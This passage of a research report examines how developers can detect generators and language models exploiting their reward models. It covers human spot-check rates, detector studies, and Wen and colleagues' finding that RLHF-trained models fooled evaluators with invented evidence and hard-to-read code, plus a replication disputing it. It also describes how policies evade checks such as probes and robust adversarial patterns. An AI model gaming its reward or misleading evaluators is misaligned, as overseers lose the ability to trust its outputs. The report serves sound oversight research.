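| 0.5 | 92% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 598 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 5,990 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

$q$ is zero for a faint checkerboard because a reviewer cannot see it with the naked eye. For an invented page number, $q$ depends on whether the reviewer has time to visit the archive.

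A signal that looks ordinary also has a $q$ near zero in any single output, but people can find it by counting how often it appears across many outputs. Suppose the share of summaries with a year in the first sentence rises from 30% to 80% during training. Comparing about 12 summaries from before training with 12 from after gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. However, the reviewer has to know to count years. Software that tests 1,000 features at once would flag about 50 by chance even if none had changed. With a threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely, the reviewer would need about 36 summaries from each version for the same 80% chance.

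### Reviewers who share a blind spot

The formula overstates the chance of detection if a reviewer misses every affected output for the same reason. Suppose $q$ is 0.5 because half of all reviewers always recognize the exploit and the other half never do. One reviewer who reads all 100 outputs has about a 50% chance of catching it, not the 92% given by the formula. If five reviewers read 20 outputs each, the chance that at least one of them catches it is 86%.

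Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022) tested 306 people and found that their ability to detect manipulated face images varied widely (*Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*). Confidence is a poor way to choose among reviewers, since most people overestimate their ability to spot AI-generated faces (ANU, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, 2026).

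Affected outputs can also cluster, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins did in its Nerdy personality. If an exploit appears only with one kind of prompt, reviewers can't find it in a sample that leaves out those prompts.

Finally, $q$ may fall when $p$ does, because people who rarely find a problem may stop looking carefully. *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* found that people caught significantly fewer fakes under more realistic conditions, such as rare fakes and divided attention, than in controlled laboratory settings. An experiment where half the items are fake may therefore overestimate $q$ for a real spot-check.

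### Correcting for false alarms

Reviewers also flag outputs that have nothing wrong with them. If they flag a share $f$ of unaffected outputs, and treat affected outputs they don't recognize in the same way, the share of affected outputs they flag is

$$h = q + (1-q)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{h-f}{1-f}$$

A reviewer who flags 24% of all outputs, affected or not, will flag 24% of the affected ones without recognizing any of them. In a sample of ten outputs, this reviewer has a 94% chance of flagging at least one, even if the model has no problem. A flag therefore counts as a catch only if someone can confirm it, for instance by looking up a citation. A vague feeling that a picture looks wrong doesn't count, because nobody can confirm it.

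### People against detectors

Recent studies of generated pictures and videos measure both $h$ and $f$. They ask people whether an item is real or generated. A reviewer checking a generator's output already knows it is all generated, but the results still show how well people notice faint traces and how their errors compare with those of software.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people five-second silent clips of a person speaking. An estimated 118 participants completed 232 sessions and could replay each clip up to ten times. They recognized 52.6% of clips from seven recent video generators as fake and mistook 24.0% of real clips for fakes.

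When one generator, LTX 2.3, made clips starting from the first frame of a real video, people flagged 25.2% of them as fake. This was almost the same as the rate for real clips, so people apparently saw no sign that the generated ones were fake. But three detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8% AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip (guessing gives 50%). The detectors were therefore using traces that people couldn't see.

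Detectors can also do poorly on clips that people recognize as fake. People flagged 76.5% of clips from Grok Imagine, while the AUROC of the nine detectors on those clips ranged from 13.6% to 66.5%. All nine had been trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. Retraining the best one on clips from a different recent generator raised its AUROC on Grok Imagine from 66.5% to 96.8%.

Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, built a harder test of 10,000 videos. They compressed each video as social media platforms do and removed clues such as unusual playback speed. None of the 18 detectors caught more than 15% of the fakes when set to flag 1% of real videos. On a subset of 22 clips, 225 people were right 54.7% of the time, about the score they would have got by calling every clip fake. The 13 AI specialists among them did no better than the students.

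People do much better with clean portraits. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,667 adults judged portraits and were right 85% of the time. Average accuracy ranged from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models on the same portraits, and the best, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 92.8%.

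The next table applies the correction for false alarms. The last column gives the share of flags that would be right if only 5% of items were fake.

| Who judged | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Corrected $q$ | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Shykula and colleagues, all generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.38 | 10% |
| People, Shykula and colleagues, LTX clips | 25.2% | 24.0% | 0.02 | 5% |
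| People, Liu and colleagues | 44.5% | 33.1% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Adults, Kim and colleagues | 84.7% | 14.3% | 0.82 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5, Kim and colleagues | 100% | 22.7% | 1.00 | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Kim and colleagues | 87.1% | 1.5% | 0.87 | 75% |

Claude Fable 5 caught every generated portrait, but about four in five of its flags would be wrong if fakes were this rare. GPT-5.6 Sol's low false-alarm rate is based on one mistake in 66 real photographs, so its 75% figure is very uncertain.

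How well people identify AI-generated images depends heavily on the images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used pictures chosen to be difficult and found an average accuracy of 54%, with little improvement when people tried again. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues) analysed about 287,000 judgments from an online quiz and found a success rate of 62%. TechSpot reported a 95% success rate for a detector that Microsoft was developing.

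Examples can help people recognize AI images. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), a few examples raised the detection rate from 42.07% to 55.86%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 22.46% to 18.08%. The corrected $q$ therefore rose from 0.25 to 0.46. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) found that teaching people the typical flaws of a particular generator worked better than general training. But both kinds of teaching require visible flaws and someone who already knows what to look for.

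### Measuring quality without seeing the signal

People who can't see a signal can still test whether the outputs have improved. Developers can take outputs for the same prompts from before and after training, hide which is which, and ask raters to choose the better one. If the critic's score has risen a lot but the newer outputs win only half the time, the higher score doesn't reflect anything the raters value. Comparing pairs also reduces the bias that arises because some people flag more than others. Nichols and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions are especially prone to such bias, but that it has minimal effect on comparisons if the order is random.

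The number of comparisons needed to tell a true win rate $w$ from 50% is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w - 0.5}\right)^2$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons, 60% about 190, and 52% about 4,900. At the pace of the contractors who compared short video clips for Christiano and colleagues, 780 comparisons would take 39 to 65 minutes, though judging long answers takes far longer.

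Fewer comparisons can be enough to refute a critic's prediction. In the theory section's example, changing every pixel value by one brightness step led a linear critic to predict a 64% win rate. If people can't see the change, the true rate is 50%, and about 95 comparisons have an 80% chance of showing that the prediction is wrong. Alazraki and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice, where an AI judge's scores rose clearly but blind expert ratings hardly changed.

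A result near 50% is compatible with some improvement. With 780 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. That margin assumes independent choices, so a few raters with strong shared tastes provide less information than the number of comparisons suggests.

The test is harder to interpret when quality and the hidden signal rise together. Suppose a reward model's score rises by 2 points, 1 from clearer pictures and 1 from an invisible pattern. People prefer the new pictures 73% of the time, which looks like success. A 2-point rise predicts 88%, and that gap is the only clue to the pattern. But an overconfident reward model would produce the same gap without any hidden pattern.

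A hidden pattern may also sway the raters directly. The perception experiments with unlimited viewing time found shifts of only a few percentage points, too small to explain a 73% win rate. Persuasive text can mislead raters far more than such patterns do.

### When the human rating is misled

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this problem, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained two language models, each with about 7 billion parameters. The first answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In separate runs, the researchers trained it against two reward models, one built from general chatbot preferences and the other from human judgments of arguments about such stories. The second language model wrote programs and was rewarded for programs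 that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the answers. The judges had three minutes for a story question and ten for a program, earned bonuses for accuracy, and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after its training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
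|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the answers were hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. The share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 59% to 35%, so training had lowered $q$. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs produced after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't making less effort.

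The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues warned that spot-checks might miss such a problem, because developers can be misled too.

Later work casts doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, explains that the code cut each story to 482 tokens during training, although the stories average about 5,000, so in most cases the model couldn't have known the answer. The reward models didn't receive the story either, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

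Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using the full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. This time, the reward and the true accuracy rose together. When they removed the previously missing text again, accuracy was considerably lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

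The replicators didn't rerun the other two set-ups or the human study. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, which they thought might explain part of the effect but probably not most of it. The original researchers replied that many developers shorten inputs this way, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated human raters who lack time to read it.

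The human results still show that people can approve more answers while judging them less accurately, but the experiment is now weak evidence that well-run training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a different setting. After a model was trained on feedback, evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating. On a set of marketplace conversations, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

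Blind ratings can't expose this problem if every rater works under the same limits. Developers can give a few raters the source documents and much more time, then compare their verdicts with those of the other raters. In Wang and colleagues' audit experiment, occasional checks by a better evaluator reduced exploitation, although that evaluator was a pair of models rather than a person.

### Amplification and frequency analysis

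Software can make faint patterns visible, as when Chu and colleagues raised the contrast of CycleGAN's maps. In *Deepfake Caricatures* (2022), Fosco, Josephs and colleagues tested how much amplification helps viewers. They asked people to paint over the parts of fake videos that looked wrong, and trained a network to predict those areas. Their system then exaggerated frame-to-frame movement in those areas. People recognized 53% of difficult fakes without help, 78% when a text label marked them as fake, and 94% when the system had exaggerated their flaws.

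The researchers amplified only videos they knew were fake, so the 94% doesn't measure false alarms or show how well amplification would work in a spot-check. The network may also fail to amplify patterns that nobody can see, because it learned from flaws that people had marked.

General contrast amplification doesn't have this limitation, but it also reveals sensor noise and compression marks in ordinary photographs. Frequency analysis has a similar problem, since generated pictures contain regular peaks whether or not their generator exploited a critic. It is therefore more useful to compare pictures made before and after training from the same prompts and starting noise.

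Developers also have an advantage over journalists and social media companies because they have the original files. Liu and colleagues found that one frequency-based detector's AUROC fell from 93% to about 50% after five rounds of compression. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that resizing a picture and saving it once as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered trained detectors' performance by 19 to 27 points.

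If training penalizes the traces that the aid reveals, the generator learns to remove or move them. Schwarz and colleagues' extra frequency discriminator, for example, weakened the traces but worsened FID. Fosco and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their system to make better fakes.

### Rescoring altered copies

To see whether a gain comes from a faint pattern, developers can compare how much slight noise or compression lowers the score before and after training:

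$$D = \left[r(x_{\text{new}}) - r(T(x_{\text{new}}))\right] - \left[r(x_{\text{old}}) - r(T(x_{\text{old}}))\right]$$

Here $r$ is the critic's score and $T$ is the alteration. In the invented checkerboard example, the average score rose from 6.1 to 7.4. If mild compression lowers the old pictures to 6.0 and the new ones to 6.3, the new pictures lose 1.1 points and the old ones lose 0.1, so $D$ is 1.0. Most of the 1.3-point gain then came from something the compression removed.

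Blurring could also lower the critic's score by removing real detail. The score will drop more for a generator that has learned to draw individual hairs than for one that draws a smooth mass. A blind comparison of the new pictures with their blurred copies helps to tell these cases apart, because people will notice the loss of the hairs but not the loss of the checkerboard pattern.

The test worked well on CycleGAN, whose hidden code didn't survive JPEG compression. But some invisible patterns are sturdier. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked detectors that pass a picture through an image generator's encoder and decoder. A picture that comes back almost unchanged was probably generated. The attack adds a change $\eta$ to the picture $x$ that makes reconstruction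 as poor as possible:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty < \epsilon} \; \mathrm{LPIPS}\left(x + \eta,\; \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x + \eta))\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{D}$ are the encoder and decoder, $\epsilon$ is the largest permitted change to any value, and LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look. The researchers tried limits from 1 to 10 brightness steps. All three detectors got substantially worse as the limit rose, and the attack still worked after compression and blurring, although its formula took no account of either.

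If developers train on the scores of altered copies, patterns that don't survive the alteration no longer earn a reward, and training instead rewards the generator for finding patterns that do.

### Critics kept out of training

A second critic that was never used in training can check the first. When the first critic's score improves and the second's doesn't, the gain may come from exploiting the first critic. This comparison revealed the problem when Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID, where lower is better, but the CLIP-based distance barely changed.

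The second critic has to differ in more than its weights. Demchenko and colleagues found that the same altered pictures fooled all three detectors, because all three rely on reconstruction. They also describe an earlier attack that used only a substitute classifier but still cut the target detector's AUROC from 95% to 22%, which means it usually rated real photographs as more suspicious than fakes.

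People can serve as one of the independent critics. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) cites research showing that people and detectors make different errors, and that crowds can do better when they have a machine's prediction. Shykula and colleagues' results for LTX and Grok Imagine fit this. But combining people and software doesn't help detect a signal that both miss.

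False alarms are common because critics disagree even when neither is being exploited, as HPSv2 and PickScore do about bright, vivid pictures. AI judges also vary in how readily they flag pictures. Among the models Kim and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.8 called 68% of real photographs AI-generated, while Llama 4 Maverick flagged only 1.5% but missed most of the fakes. When the researchers repeated the test with different examples, a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures, on average. Developers should therefore measure how often a second critic raises false alarms on outputs from before training.

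The second critic is no longer an independent check once training uses its score. When Wang and colleagues trained on the lower of two critics' scores, the policy's win rate fell. FAR.AI warned that a critic can also lose its independence more slowly if developers keep discarding training runs that it scores badly.

### Looking inside the critic

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity represents. In principle, developers could use it to discover that a reward model responds to a checkerboard before any policy exploits it. Wen and colleagues tested a related method on policies instead of reward models, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize incorrect programs. A probe of this kind had detected deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly (AUROC 99.3%), but it did little better than guessing on the policy they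 had trained. Success on a planted weakness may therefore be poor evidence that a method will detect weaknesses that arise during training.

Asking an AI judge to explain its score is easier but may be misleading. Kim and colleagues collected 3,738 one-sentence explanations from their models. The explanations contained the sort of clues that people use, but these clues were more closely related to the model's verdict than to whether the picture was real.

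Changing an output and scoring it again gives firmer evidence because it shows what the critic responds to. But it only works for features that someone has thought to test. The features Wang and colleagues edited, together with length, explained at most about half of the unsupported gain. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof about planted sensitivities also rules out any general guarantee that an inspector will find every weak point.

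Inspecting a reward model before training gives the policy nothing new to exploit. If developers use a probe's output as a penalty during training, the probe becomes another learned critic. The policy can lower the penalty by dropping the exploit or by finding a version that the probe doesn't detect.
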